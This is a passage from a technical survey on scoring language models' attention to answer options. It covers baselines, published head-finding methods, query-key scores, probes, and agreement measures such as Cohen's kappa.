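Some options attract attention because of their wording. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge which of two responses was better and recorded attention to the words of both. The words with the highest average weight included "Yes", "No", "True" and "False", along with pieces of negations such as "doesn". An option containing one of these words might score highly for that reason alone.

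A baseline can remove such effects. The experimenter keeps the options exactly as they are, replaces the question $q$ with a neutral text $q_0$, and subtracts:

$$S_{\text{adj}}(o) = S(o \mid q) - S(o \mid q_0)$$

In the example prompt, "Which of these would you rather do?" could be replaced with "Here are two lines of plain text." Both are eight tokens long under the tokenizer assumed there, so every later token keeps its position.

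Suppose the neutral version of the four-head example gives averaged masses of 0.06 for A and 0.13 for B. The real question raises A by 0.04 and B by 0.015, so the adjusted score favours A even though the raw score favoured B.

Subtraction can mislead when the question changes the total attention on the options. If the masses are 0.20 and 0.10 with the neutral text and 0.10 and 0.05 with the question, A's adjusted score is lower than B's, even though A still gets exactly twice as much attention as B. Subtracting log ratios avoids this:

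$$\log\frac{S(A \mid q)}{S(B \mid q)} - \log\frac{S(A \mid q_0)}{S(B \mid q_0)}$$

The result is 0 in this case and 0.40, in favour of A, in the previous one.

No text is perfectly neutral, because a model that sees two options and an instruction to reply with a letter may start choosing between them anyway. The baseline then contains part of the preference, so subtracting it makes the preference look too small. Using several neutral texts shows how much the result depends on the wording.

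Song and colleagues corrected for wording in a different way, by asking the same thing in two formats. In one, the model replied "Yes" or "No", and in the other it chose between two options with the same meanings. For each format they calculated $\Delta$, the accuracy on questions where the negative answer was correct minus the accuracy on questions where the positive answer was correct. Their negative bias score is

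$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_{\text{yes/no}} - \Delta_{\text{choice}}\right).$$

In a preliminary test of four models, $\Delta$ was consistently larger in the yes/no format, which suggests that the models favoured the word "No" more than the judgment it expressed. Song and colleagues measured answers rather than attention, but the same subtraction would work for attention scores. If "No" outscores "Yes" by much more than the matching options differ in the other format, most of the gap probably comes from the word itself.

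### How published recipes differ

Published methods make nearly every one of these choices differently, and they serve different purposes:

| Work | Read from | Tokens | Heads | Layers | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and Kok | Final prompt token | Sum over every "A" or "B" | Mean | Last | Effect of a user's hint |
| *Attention-guided Self-reflection for Zero-shot Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* | Final prompt token | Each token separately | Sum | Mean, after comparing five choices | Detecting false answers |
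| Huang and colleagues | Verdict letter | Shares within each response | Mean | Last | Weighting words in training |
| Lan and colleagues | Final prompt token, then each output token | Each token separately | Maximum | Product | Finding the words behind an answer |

*Attention-guided Self-reflection for Zero-shot Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* computes a *token contribution score* by adding up the weights of all heads in a layer. Within one model, this sum ranks the tokens in the same order as a mean, but it is larger in models with more heads. The method keeps the two thirds of the question's tokens with the highest scores, asks the model the shortened question, and checks whether the answer stays the same. It treats a changed answer as a sign that the original answer was false.

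The study compared five ways of handling the layers, on four models and three sets of questions. It scored each by the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. The mean over all layers had the highest average AUC, at 0.886, followed by the middle layer (0.849), the maximum over layers (0.836), the last layer (0.822) and the first layer (0.794).

One failure involved a question asking who wrote *Nights in Rodanthe* and when it was published. The model correctly answered Nicholas Sparks and 2002. The shortened question left out the words that asked for the author because they had low scores. The model then gave only the year, so its original answer had depended on words that received relatively little attention.

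Huang and colleagues got a different ranking of layers. They used attention to decide how much each word should count in direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. Of the five layers they tried in a 32-layer model, the last gave the best results after training, and the first also did better than the middle ones. The two studies' results differ for the last layer, but neither study tested whether the model chose the option with more attention, so their rankings are not much of a guide for option attention scores.

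The most useful part of Huang and colleagues' recipe here is that they showed the model both orders of the two responses and averaged each word's weight:

$$a^t = \tfrac{1}{2}a^{t,\text{order 1}} + \tfrac{1}{2}a^{t,\text{order 2}}$$

For an option attention score, this cancels any constant advantage of the first position or its label. But Huang and colleagues then rescaled the weights to sum to 1 within each response. Both responses then have the same total, so the final weights cannot be used to tell which one received more attention. Using this method to compare options requires leaving out the rescaling. Huang and colleagues also reset the weight of each response's first token to the average, because that token was an attention sink.

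The reading position would also need to move one token earlier, because Huang and colleagues describe the weights as running from the verdict, the "A" or "B" the model gives as its answer.

Lan and colleagues' method, the Multi-Layer Attention Consistency Score (MACS), looks for tokens that receive strong attention in layer after layer. For each token $i$, it takes the largest weight from any head in a layer, mixes in a constant, and multiplies the results for all layers. For the first output token, the score is

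$$C_i = \prod_{l} \left(0.8 \max_h a^{(l,h)}_{n,i} + 0.2\right).$$

The constant 0.2 prevents one layer with no attention from reducing the whole product to zero. MACS then expresses each token's score as a number of standard deviations above or below the average for the input.

Because MACS multiplies its per-layer factors, it can score tokens very differently from a mean. Each factor equals 0.2 times $(1 + 4\max_h a)$, so only the part in brackets differs between tokens. In a 32-layer model, for example, one token might have a largest weight of 0.1 in every layer, and another might have 0.8 in four layers and 0 in the rest. Both sets of weights add up to 3.2, so a mean over layers would tie the two tokens. MACS gives the first token $1.4^{32}$, or about 47,000, times the minimum score, and the second only $4.2^4$, or about 311, times the minimum.

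This is a drawback if the model selects its answer in just a few layers, as the results of Adiga and colleagues and of Tulchinskii and colleagues suggest it may. The option those layers attend to could score lower than one that gets a little attention in every layer.

Lan and colleagues tested MACS on 350 questions about short passages, measuring how well it ranked the words of the correct answer above the rest of the passage. It scored 0.601, compared with 0.147 for attention rollout and 0.113 for random scores. The score fell to 0.570 when they replaced the maximum over heads with the mean, and to 0.546 when they removed the constant. The first drop, 0.031, is about as large as the margin of error they give for the full method (±0.03), although they call the maximum critical.

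The evaluation also used the best moment in each reply, chosen with the help of the known answer. Preference questions have no correct answer to guide that choice, so results on them could be worse.

### A rise in attention with two explanations

Sun and Kok's study shows how much can depend on one of these choices, the rule for which tokens to count. The table gives their attention figures for the plain question and for the version in which a user suggested (B).

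| Model | Prompt | "A" | "B" | B-to-A ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | Plain | 0.0066 | 0.0112 | 1.71 |
| Vicuna | With suggestion | 0.0044 | 0.0202 | 4.63 |
| Mistral | Plain | 0.0016 | 0.0007 | 0.44 |
| Mistral | With suggestion | 0.0011 | 0.0231 | 20.3 |

The added attention to "B" may have gone to the option's label or to the extra "B" in the suggestion (see the first section). Sun and Kok report only the sums, which fit either explanation. If attention to the label had not changed, the "B" in the suggestion would account for 97% of Mistral's total and 44% of Vicuna's.

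The fall in attention to "A" is also inconclusive, because the suggestion adds words to the prompt, and these take some attention away from everything else. If that were the only effect, the original "A" and "B" would lose the same proportion of attention, and their ratio would stay at 1.71 in Vicuna and 0.44 in Mistral. Anyone with the recorded weights can check this by counting only the "B" that labels the option, without rerunning the models.

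A rise at the option's label would still leave a question open, since mentioning a letter might draw attention to its other occurrences even when nobody recommends it. Four added sentences of about the same length would separate the effect of mentioning "B" from the effect of recommending it:

| Added sentence | Mentions "B" | Recommends option B |
|---|---|---|
| I think the answer is (B). | Yes | Yes |
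| I think the answer isn't (B). | Yes | No |
| I think the sentence is implausible. | No | Yes |
| I think the question is short. | No | No |

Attention to the option's label reflects the mention if it follows the second column, and the recommendation if it follows the third. Either way, the model's answers should follow the third column, provided the suggestions work.

In another condition, Sun and Kok used a prompt much like the third sentence: the user remarked that the statement in question was wrong, without naming a letter. On the sports questions, this remark lowered Mistral's accuracy from 74.8% to 50.7%, while suggesting (B) lowered it to 60.6%. Recording attention for that prompt would have shown whether the label "B" gains attention when the suggestion adds no "B" to the prompt.

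The choice of token from which to read attention is another difficulty. Sun and Kok say that they put the suggestion at the end of the prompt, but also that both versions end in the token "ible". In their sports questions, option B is "implausible". If the prompts did end with the options, the final prompt token was part of option B, and it may have attended to the "B" before it only because the two belong together. Sun and Kok also asked the models to reason step by step, so the answer came well after that token.

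They also recorded attention from every token of the reply and found that attention to "B" rose towards the end, where the model states its answer. The end of the reply is a better place to measure attention, although the sum still includes the extra "B".

The attention figures come from one question per model, while the accuracy figures for the sports task come from up to 300. The suggestion changed many of the models' answers. Testing whether attention to option B changed with them would require recording the attention weight on its label for all of those questions and comparing those where the answer switched with those where it did not.

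## Finding the heads that carry the choice

The simple option attention score averages over all heads equally. If only a few heads connect the options to the answer, most of the score comes from attention that serves other purposes.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that $k$ of a model's $N$ heads select an option, and that each gives the chosen one more attention than the other by $g$. In each remaining head, the difference between the two options varies around zero from prompt to prompt, with standard deviation $\sigma$. If these heads vary independently, the chosen option's lead in the average, divided by the noise, is

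$$\frac{kg}{\sigma\sqrt{N-k}}.$$

For four selecting heads out of 1,024, with $g = 0.3$ and $\sigma = 0.05$, the result is 0.75. The average would then favour the chosen option on only about 77% of prompts, while a score from the four selecting heads would favour it on almost all of them.

A bias shared across heads distorts the average more than independent noise does. If each of the other 1,020 heads gave option A 0.002 more attention than option B, those differences would total 2.04 in favour of A. When the model chose B, the selecting heads would contribute only 1.2 in favour of B, so the average would still favour A. Swapping labels and positions cancels this bias but doesn't remove the noise.

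Heads in real models tend to give the same option the highest score, especially in early layers. In a revised version of their study, Tulchinskii and colleagues scored the options at each head of a 28-layer reasoning model by the match between query and key, then counted how many heads scored each option highest. In the first layer, option A scored highest at all 28 heads, whatever the correct answer. Just before the middle of the model, "I don't know", which the researchers had added to every question, scored highest at up to 25 of 28 heads. On a question that the model answered correctly, the right option began to score highest at more heads than any other about two thirds of the way through the layers, and reached 22 of 28 heads soon after.

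The twenty-two heads may not all affect the answer, because a head can rank the right option first without doing so. *COMPASS* (2026) reports that many heads hold information about whether an answer is correct, but very few change the answer when researchers alter their output. Finding the heads that carry the choice therefore requires testing whether each head affects the answer.

### Correct letter heads and content gatherers

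Lieberum and colleagues gave the first detailed account, using the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla and six exam subjects on which it did well. On 128 prompts, they calculated the direct effect of every head and every feed-forward block. A component's direct effect is how much its output at the final prompt token raises the correct letter's logit relative to the average for the four letters, excluding any influence through later layers. Just 45 components supplied 80% of the total positive effect, and 32 of them were heads, or 0.6% of the model's 5,120 heads.

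To check the list, they ran the model on one prompt but replaced the outputs of all 45 components with those from a second prompt that had a different correct letter. The model then mostly gave the second prompt's answer.

They sorted the heads by where they attend, multiplying each attention weight by the length of the value vector so that positions with little to copy would count for little. The groups overlap somewhat:

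- *Correct letter heads* attend from the final prompt token to the label of the correct option and raise the logit of that letter. One of these, in layer 40, had the largest direct effect in the model.
- Uniform heads attend about equally to all four labels.
- Single letter heads attend mostly to one fixed letter, whichever option is correct.
- Amplification heads attend to the last few tokens of the prompt and probably strengthen information that is already there.

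Only attention from the correct-letter heads tracks the model's choice. A single-letter head can have a sizeable effect on the output while adding only a constant bias to an option attention score.

The information about which letter to attend to has to reach the correct letter heads through the query at the final prompt token. The vector at "A" cannot contain this information, because the text of option A comes later. Lieberum and colleagues looked for its source with *path patching*, which replaces one component's output only where it enters another component, here the query of a correct letter head. They checked whether that head's attention moved to a different letter.

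The most consistent effect came from head 18 of layer 24. This head and two others, one in layer 19 and one in layer 26, attend from the final prompt token to the last tokens of the correct option's content. Lieberum and colleagues call them *content gatherers*. A content gatherer sometimes splits its attention between two options, which may reflect uncertainty about which is correct.

The head in layer 24 has little direct effect on the logits, so a ranking by direct effect would undervalue it. It influences the answer through the correct letter heads. Replacing its output and letting the later layers respond had a large effect on the answer.

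Lieberum and colleagues also asked what the correct letter heads match on. They compressed the queries and keys to three dimensions without making the heads any less effective. In that space, the keys of A, B, C and D lay at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query pointed roughly towards the correct one. When they replaced the labels with random letters such as O, E, B and P, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the effect. With numbers, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, though Chinchilla also did badly on those prompts.

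The match therefore seems to depend partly on an option's place in the list and partly on the familiar letter labels. An attention score from such heads could fall sharply when the labels change, even if the model still favours the same content. When B was the correct answer, nearly all of the 45 components also had a negative total effect, which is unexplained.

### When the choice reaches the final position

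Wiegreffe and colleagues extended this work to three open models, Olmo 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct. Besides two standard tests, they used a task in which the model needs no knowledge and only has to find the right letter. The prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists yellow among four colours.

They took pairs of prompts that differed only in the position of the correct option, such as A in one and B in the other. While the model ran on the first prompt, they replaced the vector at the final prompt token after a given layer with the corresponding vector from the second prompt. In Olmo, which has 32 layers, this switched the answer from A to B only from layer 24 onwards. By patching smaller parts of the layer, they traced the effect to its attention, and then to a single head. Across the three models, between one and three middle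 layers were responsible.

The letter itself became visible in later layers. Wiegreffe and colleagues multiplied the vector at each layer by the matrix that normally produces the logits, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. The correct letter gained most at layers 26 and 29. Attention heads separated the correct letter from the others, while the feed-forward parts raised all four alike. In each layer, only one to four of the 32 heads noticeably affected any of the letters.

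Olmo took more layers to settle on unusual labels. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, it first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt, and switched to the right set at layer 29. Patching between a prompt with letters and one with numbers, with the correct option in the same place, also pointed to layer 29. One explanation Wiegreffe and colleagues offer is that layer 24 supplies the option's place in the list and layer 29 supplies the symbol found there. If so, attention scores from the two layers would measure different things, even though they agree on ordinary prompts.

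The method requires the model to answer both prompts correctly, so these results describe only correct answers to questions with a known solution. They also show when the choice reaches the final prompt token, which may be well after the model has made it.

### The comparison decides which heads stand out

A head can attend to the chosen label without being necessary to the choice. In *Option Symbol Matters*, Yang, Jian and Li (2025) found that replacing the labels A to D with the Roman numerals i to iv lowered Mistral 7B's accuracy on a school reading test from 80.4% to 54.5%, the largest drop in their study.

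To find the heads responsible, they ran each question with two sets of labels. They replaced one head's output with its output from the other run, held the remaining heads fixed, and divided the change in the logit by the full difference between the two runs. In Llama 2 7B, only a few heads passed the 4% threshold, nearly all of them in layers 15 to 25. The two with the largest effects attended mainly to the labels, and one of them gave the predicted label the most attention.

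An experimenter looking for the model's choice would probably have picked that head. But when Yang and colleagues zeroed the outputs of the heads they had identified, accuracy rose slightly. They concluded that these heads make the model rely too much on the labels. Their correction, CEDE, adjusts the output of each of these heads in proportion to its measured effect.

Tulchinskii and colleagues got the opposite result with a different set of heads. When they removed every head of Llama 3.1 8B that selected the correct option more often than chance, accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing. The evidence was weaker for the instruction-tuned version and for a reasoning model, where removing the same number of random heads sometimes lowered accuracy by a similar amount.

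The findings conflict partly because the researchers made different comparisons. Yang and colleagues compared prompts with different label sets, so their method finds heads that respond to labels. Wiegreffe and colleagues moved the correct option, so their method finds heads that respond to its position. An experimenter looking for heads that carry a preference should compare two prompts that put the preferred content in different positions, then repeat the comparison with the labels swapped.

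Some heads affect the model's choice even though their attention doesn't distinguish between the options. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) uses path patching to find important heads in a text task about changes of viewpoint. One, in layer 22, attends to all the candidate answers. Two others, in layers 23 and 26, attend strongly to the answer the model selects. Only those two would be useful for an option attention score.

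### The query-key score

Tulchinskii and colleagues needed no intervention to choose their heads. They treated each head as though it were answering the question by itself, and kept the one that answered best. The quantity they used is the *query-key score*. For option $i$ and head $h$ in layer $l$, it is

$$S_{QK}^{(l,h)}(i) = q_n^{(l,h)} \cdot k_{t_i}^{(l,h)},$$

where $n$ is the final prompt token and $t_i$ is the token that stands for the option, usually the line break after it. The procedure has four steps:

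1. Set aside 5% of the questions, about 500 out of 10,000, with their correct answers.
2. For every head, take the option with the highest query-key score as that head's answer to each of these questions.
3. Keep the single head with the most correct answers.
4. Use that head, unchanged, on the remaining 95%.

The score leaves out the adjustment for position that Llama models make when they compute attention. These models rotate each query and key by an angle that grows with its position, a method called *rotary position embedding*. Take a query and a key that are two numbers long and point in the same direction before rotation. If the model rotates them by $\theta$ per position, their product becomes

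$$|q|\,|k|\cos\big((n - t_i)\,\theta\big),$$

so it depends on how far apart the two tokens are.

Rotating the query and keys by position can reverse the order of the options. In the example prompt with marked positions, the final prompt token is at 29, and the line breaks for options A and B are at 21 and 27. If the query has length 1 and the keys at these line breaks have lengths 3 and 2.5, all pointing in the same direction before rotation, the query-key score favours A by 3 to 2.5. With a rotation of 0.1 radians per position, the products become $3\cos 0.8 = 2.09$ and $2.5\cos 0.2 = 2.45$, so B gets more attention. The same reversal can happen in real heads, which rotate many pairs of numbers at different speeds. The softmax doesn't cause it, because it preserves the order of the options within a head.

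Leaving out the rotation removes one source of position bias, but the score then no longer describes what the head attends to. An option can have the highest score and still contribute little to the head's output.

The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy when the prompt contained no solved examples. Each question had four real options and two that were never correct ("I don't know" and "None of the above"). The last column uses a method by Zheng and colleagues that estimates the model's bias towards each label on a small sample and removes it from the answers.

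| Test | Model's answer | Query-key score | Attention weight | Model's answer, corrected for label bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.0% | 63.4% | 62.7% | 62.4% |
| CosmosQA (everyday situations) | 80.6% | 84.0% | 84.2% | 84.7% |
| HellaSwag | 38.8% | 63.4% | 59.5% | 63.0% |
| HaluDialogue (choosing a reply) | 51.2% | 57.0% | 56.6% | 58.3% |

The best head beats the model's own answer on every test. However, correcting the answers for label bias works about as well, so most of the head's advantage here may come from avoiding that bias rather than from knowledge that the later layers lost. Tulchinskii and colleagues argue that bias is only part of the explanation. Their Llama 2 7B results support this, since the correction lowered MMLU accuracy from 26.7% to 15.5%, while the query-key score raised it to 33.6%.

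With five solved examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B's own answers caught up with the head's on MMLU and CosmosQA and came within 1.3 points on HellaSwag. The head still led by 5.7 points on HaluDialogue.

Four heads, in layers 16, 17 and 18, were more accurate than the model's answers on all four tests. Tulchinskii and colleagues also picked heads using artificial questions that only required finding the option that matched a given word. Those heads did nearly as well on MMLU as heads chosen on MMLU itself (61.7% against 63.4%), but much worse on HellaSwag (49.1% against 63.4%). Matching a word and choosing a plausible continuation seem to depend on partly different heads.

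The location of the heads also varies between models and methods:

| Model | What the researchers found | Layers | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 70B | Content gatherers | 19, 24 and 26 of 80 | 24–33% |
| Chinchilla 70B | Strongest correct letter head | 40 of 80 | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Most of the reliable heads by query-key score | 12–21 of 32 | 38–66% |
| Llama 2 7B | Heads that respond to the label set | 15–25 of 32 | 47–78% |
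| Olmo 7B Instruct | Layer where the choice arrives | 24 of 32 | 75% |

Adiga and colleagues found the most attention on the more probable candidate in the last third of the layers, but an average over those layers would miss everything in the first three rows. Searching the whole model is safer than assuming the heads are at a particular depth.

### Query-key scores after reasoning

In *Think, Align, Select*, Obozov, Tulchinskii and colleagues applied the query-key score to models prompted to reason before answering. They took the query from the token just before the final letter in the model's reply and, as before, the keys from the line breaks after the options in the prompt. Because of the causal mask, the reasoning cannot change those keys, so it can affect the score only through the query.

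They used MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with up to ten options. The table gives the accuracy of four of the eight models.

| Model | Immediate answer | Query-key score | Answer after reasoning | Query-key score after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.8% | 33.4% | 36.8% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 16.6% | 49.3% | 35.2% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 15.4% | 45.0% | 44.0% | 42.3% |
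| Qwen3 32B | 23.2% | 44.4% | 37.7% | 37.2% |

When the models had to reply immediately, one well-chosen head could be two or three times as accurate as the reply. Most of these models were trained to reason at length, and their immediate replies were barely better than guessing. Their low scores may be due more to the format than to a failure to work out the answer.

After reasoning, the advantage disappeared for the Qwen3 models. The query-key score became less accurate in all three that Obozov and colleagues tested, but it improved clearly in Llama 3.1 8B. The Qwen3 results conflict with their claim that reasoning systematically strengthens the match between queries and keys. The difference between the models may arise because a model that has already written its conclusion can copy the letter from its own text instead of matching the question against the options in the prompt. A head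 chosen on immediate answers should therefore be selected and tested again before it is used after reasoning.

### The model can settle on an option before its letter

All the attention scores so far are measured from the final prompt token. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, examined what the model already represents before that token. They studied Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, mainly on 2,365 four-option school science questions.

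Wong and colleagues trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a model's internal vectors. One set of probes predicted which option was correct from the vectors at the tokens after the list, starting with the line break after the last option. With the labels in their usual order, "the third option" and "option C" are the same answer, so a successful probe could be detecting either the position or the label. To distinguish the two, they shuffled the labels without moving the option texts and tested the same probes again.

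At the line break after the last option, the probes could still decode the position of the correct text in the middle layers, but not its label. At the "Answer: (" near the end of the prompt, they could decode the label in the late layers, but no longer the position. The models apparently select the content first and attach the letter to it later.

This limits what a score based only on labels can show. Attention from the final prompt token to "A" belongs to the second stage, in which the model looks up the letter for an option it has already selected. If the lookup goes wrong, the label score will be highest for the wrong letter, while the content score may still be highest for the option selected earlier. Measuring both scores on the same prompt can therefore distinguish a change of preference from a labelling error. A label-only score may also miss the heads that select the option, since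 the decision heads that Sun and colleagues found in their study of persuasion attend mainly to the line breaks after the options.

A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test for use, Wong and colleagues took the part of the vector that the probes read and swapped in the corresponding part from a different prompt. The swap had almost no effect on the answer at the line break after the last option, but a large effect at the opening bracket just before the reply. The record of the winning option at the line break may be a by-product, or the model may store a second copy elsewhere.

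A further experiment suggests that marks on the individual options do affect the choice. Wong and colleagues had trained a probe to predict, from the line break after each option, whether that option was correct. They altered prompts by swapping the correct option's label or contents with another option's, then transferred only the strength of this correctness signal from the original run. An effect of 1 means that the transfer fully restored the original letter's logit.

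When Wong and colleagues matched the options by label, the effect was 0.87 and 0.75 in Llama and 0.45 and 0.38 in Qwen. When they matched them by content, it was close to zero or negative. They take this to mean that the signal is tied to the label, but there is a simpler explanation. Matching by content gives a strong signal to the correct option, which already has one, so little should change. Matching by label gives the strong signal to a wrong option, and the model then tends to answer with that option's letter. On this reading, both models use a mark of correctness stored at the end of each option, Llama more than Qwen.

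### Options that depend on what comes later

A mark on each option cannot be the whole explanation. Suppose the question is which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, and the first option is "rock". When the model processes that option, it hasn't yet reached the other hand, which determines whether rock should be marked as the winner. Giving every hand a fixed score and comparing the scores at the end would also fail, because paper would have to score higher than rock, scissors higher than paper, and rock higher than scissors, which is impossible.

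The same problem arises whenever the question comes after its options, because the option vectors then contain no information about the question. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B still did far better than guessing on MMLU in this order. Marks of correctness on the options cannot explain that result. In several Llama 3 models, nearly the same heads contribute most directly to the answer whether the question comes before or after the options. If the models relied on such marks whenever they were available, one might expect different heads in each case.

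The objection is convincing against marks of correctness as a general mechanism, but models may still use them in many ordinary questions. Llama 3.1 8B did much better with the question first, as we would expect if the marks helped. The overlap between the heads is also weaker evidence than it seems, because heads with large direct effects come at the end of the process, and the same correct-letter heads could receive their information from different places in the two arrangements.

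The objection also doesn't apply to the last option. By the end of the second hand, the model has processed both hands and the question, so the line break there can hold the result of the whole comparison. This fits the finding that the winner's position can be read at that point.

It also makes attention scores ambiguous. If a head attends strongly from the final prompt token to the line break after option B, it may be selecting B, or it may be fetching the result of the comparison, which could be A. Reversing the order of the options helps distinguish the two. A head that selects content will shift its attention to B's new position, while a head that fetches the result will keep attending to the last line break.

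### Choosing heads for preference questions

Heads chosen to find correct answers may not track preferences, because the selection favours heads that pick the correct answer even when the model's own answer is wrong. In one reasoning model, the head that Tulchinskii and colleagues selected gave the correct answer to 24% of the MMLU questions that the model got wrong, and to 48% of the CosmosQA questions it got wrong. An answer key shows that the head did better on those questions, but preferences have no answer key. If the same head favours the poem while the model consistently chooses the program, the head may be responding to something other than preference.

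Heads transfer poorly from word matching to HellaSwag, which is another reason for caution. If they don't carry over reliably between kinds of exam question, there is little reason to assume they will carry over to "would you rather" questions.

It is better to select heads on preference questions from the start. The model's own consistent choices can take the place of the answer key:

1. Divide the questions into a selection set and a test set. Keep all versions of a question in the same set, and put some subjects only in the test set.
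2. Ask each question in all four combinations of label and order. In the selection set, use only the questions on which the model chooses the same content every time.
3. For each head, average the difference between the two options' scores over the four versions, and count how often the result favours the content that the model chose.
4. Choose a head or a small group of heads, and fix the option token and the scoring rule along with them.
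5. Apply the fixed score to the test set without any further adjustment.

Averaging over the four versions in step 3 matters because a simpler criterion can select the wrong heads. For example, Rosenthal and colleagues looked for heads with a wide gap in attention between the two most attended labels, but a head that always attends to the same letter would easily pass that test.

Tulchinskii and colleagues also propose a first filter that needs no answers at all. Let $\bar m$ be the average attention that a head gives to the option tokens in total, and $f$ the share of questions on which its most frequent favourite comes out on top. The head's score is

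$$\bar m\,(1 - f).$$

A head that always favours the first option has $f = 1$ and scores 0. One that puts half its attention on the options and favours one option 60% of the time scores 0.2. The filter finds heads that attend to the options and vary their choice, but a head that varies its choice at random can also pass. Some high-scoring heads in Llama 3.1 8B were poor at selecting the right option.

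The separate test set is essential because there are so many heads to choose from. If 1,024 heads independently picked answers at random on 50 two-option questions, there would be about a 75% chance that at least one agreed with the model on 72% or more of them. With 500 questions, the best head would reach only about 57%. Real heads are not independent, so these figures are only a guide, but 70% agreement on a small selection set is very weak evidence that a head carries the model's choice.

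Interventions can improve the selection of heads if there is time to run them. *MultAttnAttrib* (2026) looked for the heads that locate evidence in long documents with text and images, using 90 labelled examples for selection and a separate 608 for testing. Choosing heads by their causal effect consistently worked better than choosing them by how strongly they attended to the evidence. An experimenter could shortlist heads by attention and then keep only those whose output affects the model's choice, using only the selection set for both steps.

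The final test should include labels that were not used to select the heads, such as Q and Z. When Tulchinskii and colleagues tried new symbols on their artificial questions, the four best heads of Llama 2 7B became less accurate, while a head in layer 12 remained stable. The best heads of Llama 3 8B were much less affected. If the model keeps choosing the same content under the new labels but the head's score no longer matches that choice, the head was probably responding to the familiar letters. The head should also pass on the subjects reserved for the test set, because a head that works with different labels may still respond only to the kind of content used to select it.

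## Checking the score against the model's answers

After fixing the heads, the option tokens and the scoring rule, an experimenter can use the test set to check the weakest of the three claims, that the score predicts the model's answer. For each prompt, the experimenter records which option has the higher attention score and which label has the higher logit.

### Agreement, kappa and correlation

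The *agreement rate*, $p_o$, is the share of prompts on which the two match. It can be high merely because the score and the model share a habit, such as favouring A. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It compares the agreement rate with $p_e$, the rate that chance would produce given how often each of them picks each category:

$$p_e = \sum_c s_c\, m_c, \qquad \kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

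where $s_c$ is the share of prompts on which the score favours category $c$ and $m_c$ is the share on which the model chooses it. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative for anything worse than chance.

*Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (Liu, Tang and Tung, 2026) checks its data by comparing a language model's right-or-wrong marks with human marks on 100 answers. The marks agreed 98% of the time, with a kappa of 0.96. These figures imply that $p_e$ was about 0.5, as it would be with an even mix of right and wrong answers. If the model and the humans had each marked 95% of the answers right, $p_e$ would have been 0.905, and the same 98% agreement would have given a kappa of only 0.79.

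Kappa and the agreement rate treat a narrow lead like a wide one. The *correlation with the logit difference* also uses the sizes. If $d_i$ is the score for A minus the score for B on prompt $i$, and $D_i$ is the logit difference, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)(D_i - \bar D)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2\,\sum_i (D_i - \bar D)^2}}.$$

Computing $r$ subtracts the averages, which removes any constant advantage of A, so $r$ can be 1 even when the score and the model often disagree. For example, if $d_i$ were always $D_i + 10$ and every logit difference were above −10, $r$ would be 1, but the score would favour A on every prompt. It therefore makes sense to report $r$ together with the agreement rate.

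### Two hundred prompts and a position bias

Suppose an experimenter asks 100 two-option questions in both orders, making 200 prompts, and always labels the first-listed option A. The model picks the first-listed option 140 times, and the score always ranks that option higher.

The score agrees with the model's answer on 140 of 200 prompts, or 70%. But the score favours the first line on every prompt, whatever its content, and the model chooses that line on 70% of prompts. The agreement expected by chance is therefore $p_e = 1 \times 0.7 + 0 \times 0.3 = 0.7$, and kappa is 0.

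Splitting the questions by the model's behaviour shows where the 70% comes from. Assume that the model never picks the second line in both orders:

| Model's choice across the two orders | Questions | Prompts | Prompts on which the score agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line both times | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Same content both times | 60 | 120 | 60 |
| Total | 100 | 200 | 140 |

The score matches the model's answers on all 40 questions where the model shows no preference, but it does no better than chance on the 60 where the model shows one.

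Kappa reveals this only if the categories are the two lines the options appear on. Suppose the experimenter instead labels one option of each question X and the other Y, and counts how often the score is higher for X and how often the model picks X. Each option comes first in half of the prompts, so the score is higher for X half the time. $p_e$ then falls to 0.5 and kappa rises to 0.4, although the score and the answers are the same as before.

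The correlation has the same problem. In the simple model of logits from the section on prompts, the logit difference between X and Y is $\pi + (\lambda + \rho)p$ when the first line is always A. Take the earlier biases, $\lambda = 1$ and $\rho = 0.3$, and let the preference $\pi$ average 0 over the questions with a standard deviation of 1. A score that contains nothing except position then has a correlation of

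$$\frac{1.3}{\sqrt{1 + 1.3^2}} \approx 0.79$$

with the logit difference. Averaging both quantities over the two orders before correlating them removes the effect, because the position-only score then averages exactly 0 on every question.

A simple check is to take the questions on which the model chooses the same content in both orders and count how often the score also favours that content both times. In the example, this happens on 0 of the 60 questions. If the score favoured an option at random, independently in each order, it would happen on about 15.

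Tulchinskii and colleagues used a similar measure for correct answers, called permutation accuracy, which counts a question only if the answer is right both before and after the option texts are shuffled. They selected the best head separately for each arrangement, so the two answers could come from different heads. A test of agreement should use the same head throughout. They also found that their scores were sometimes biased towards certain options, and that this bias partly matched the model's own. A shared bias inflates the agreement rate.

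Kappa doesn't correct for a shared bias that varies between questions. If the model and the score both favour A on short questions and B on long ones, kappa is 1 even though the content of the options plays no role. Changing the order and the labels, as described earlier, also exposes this bias.

### Accuracy says little about agreement

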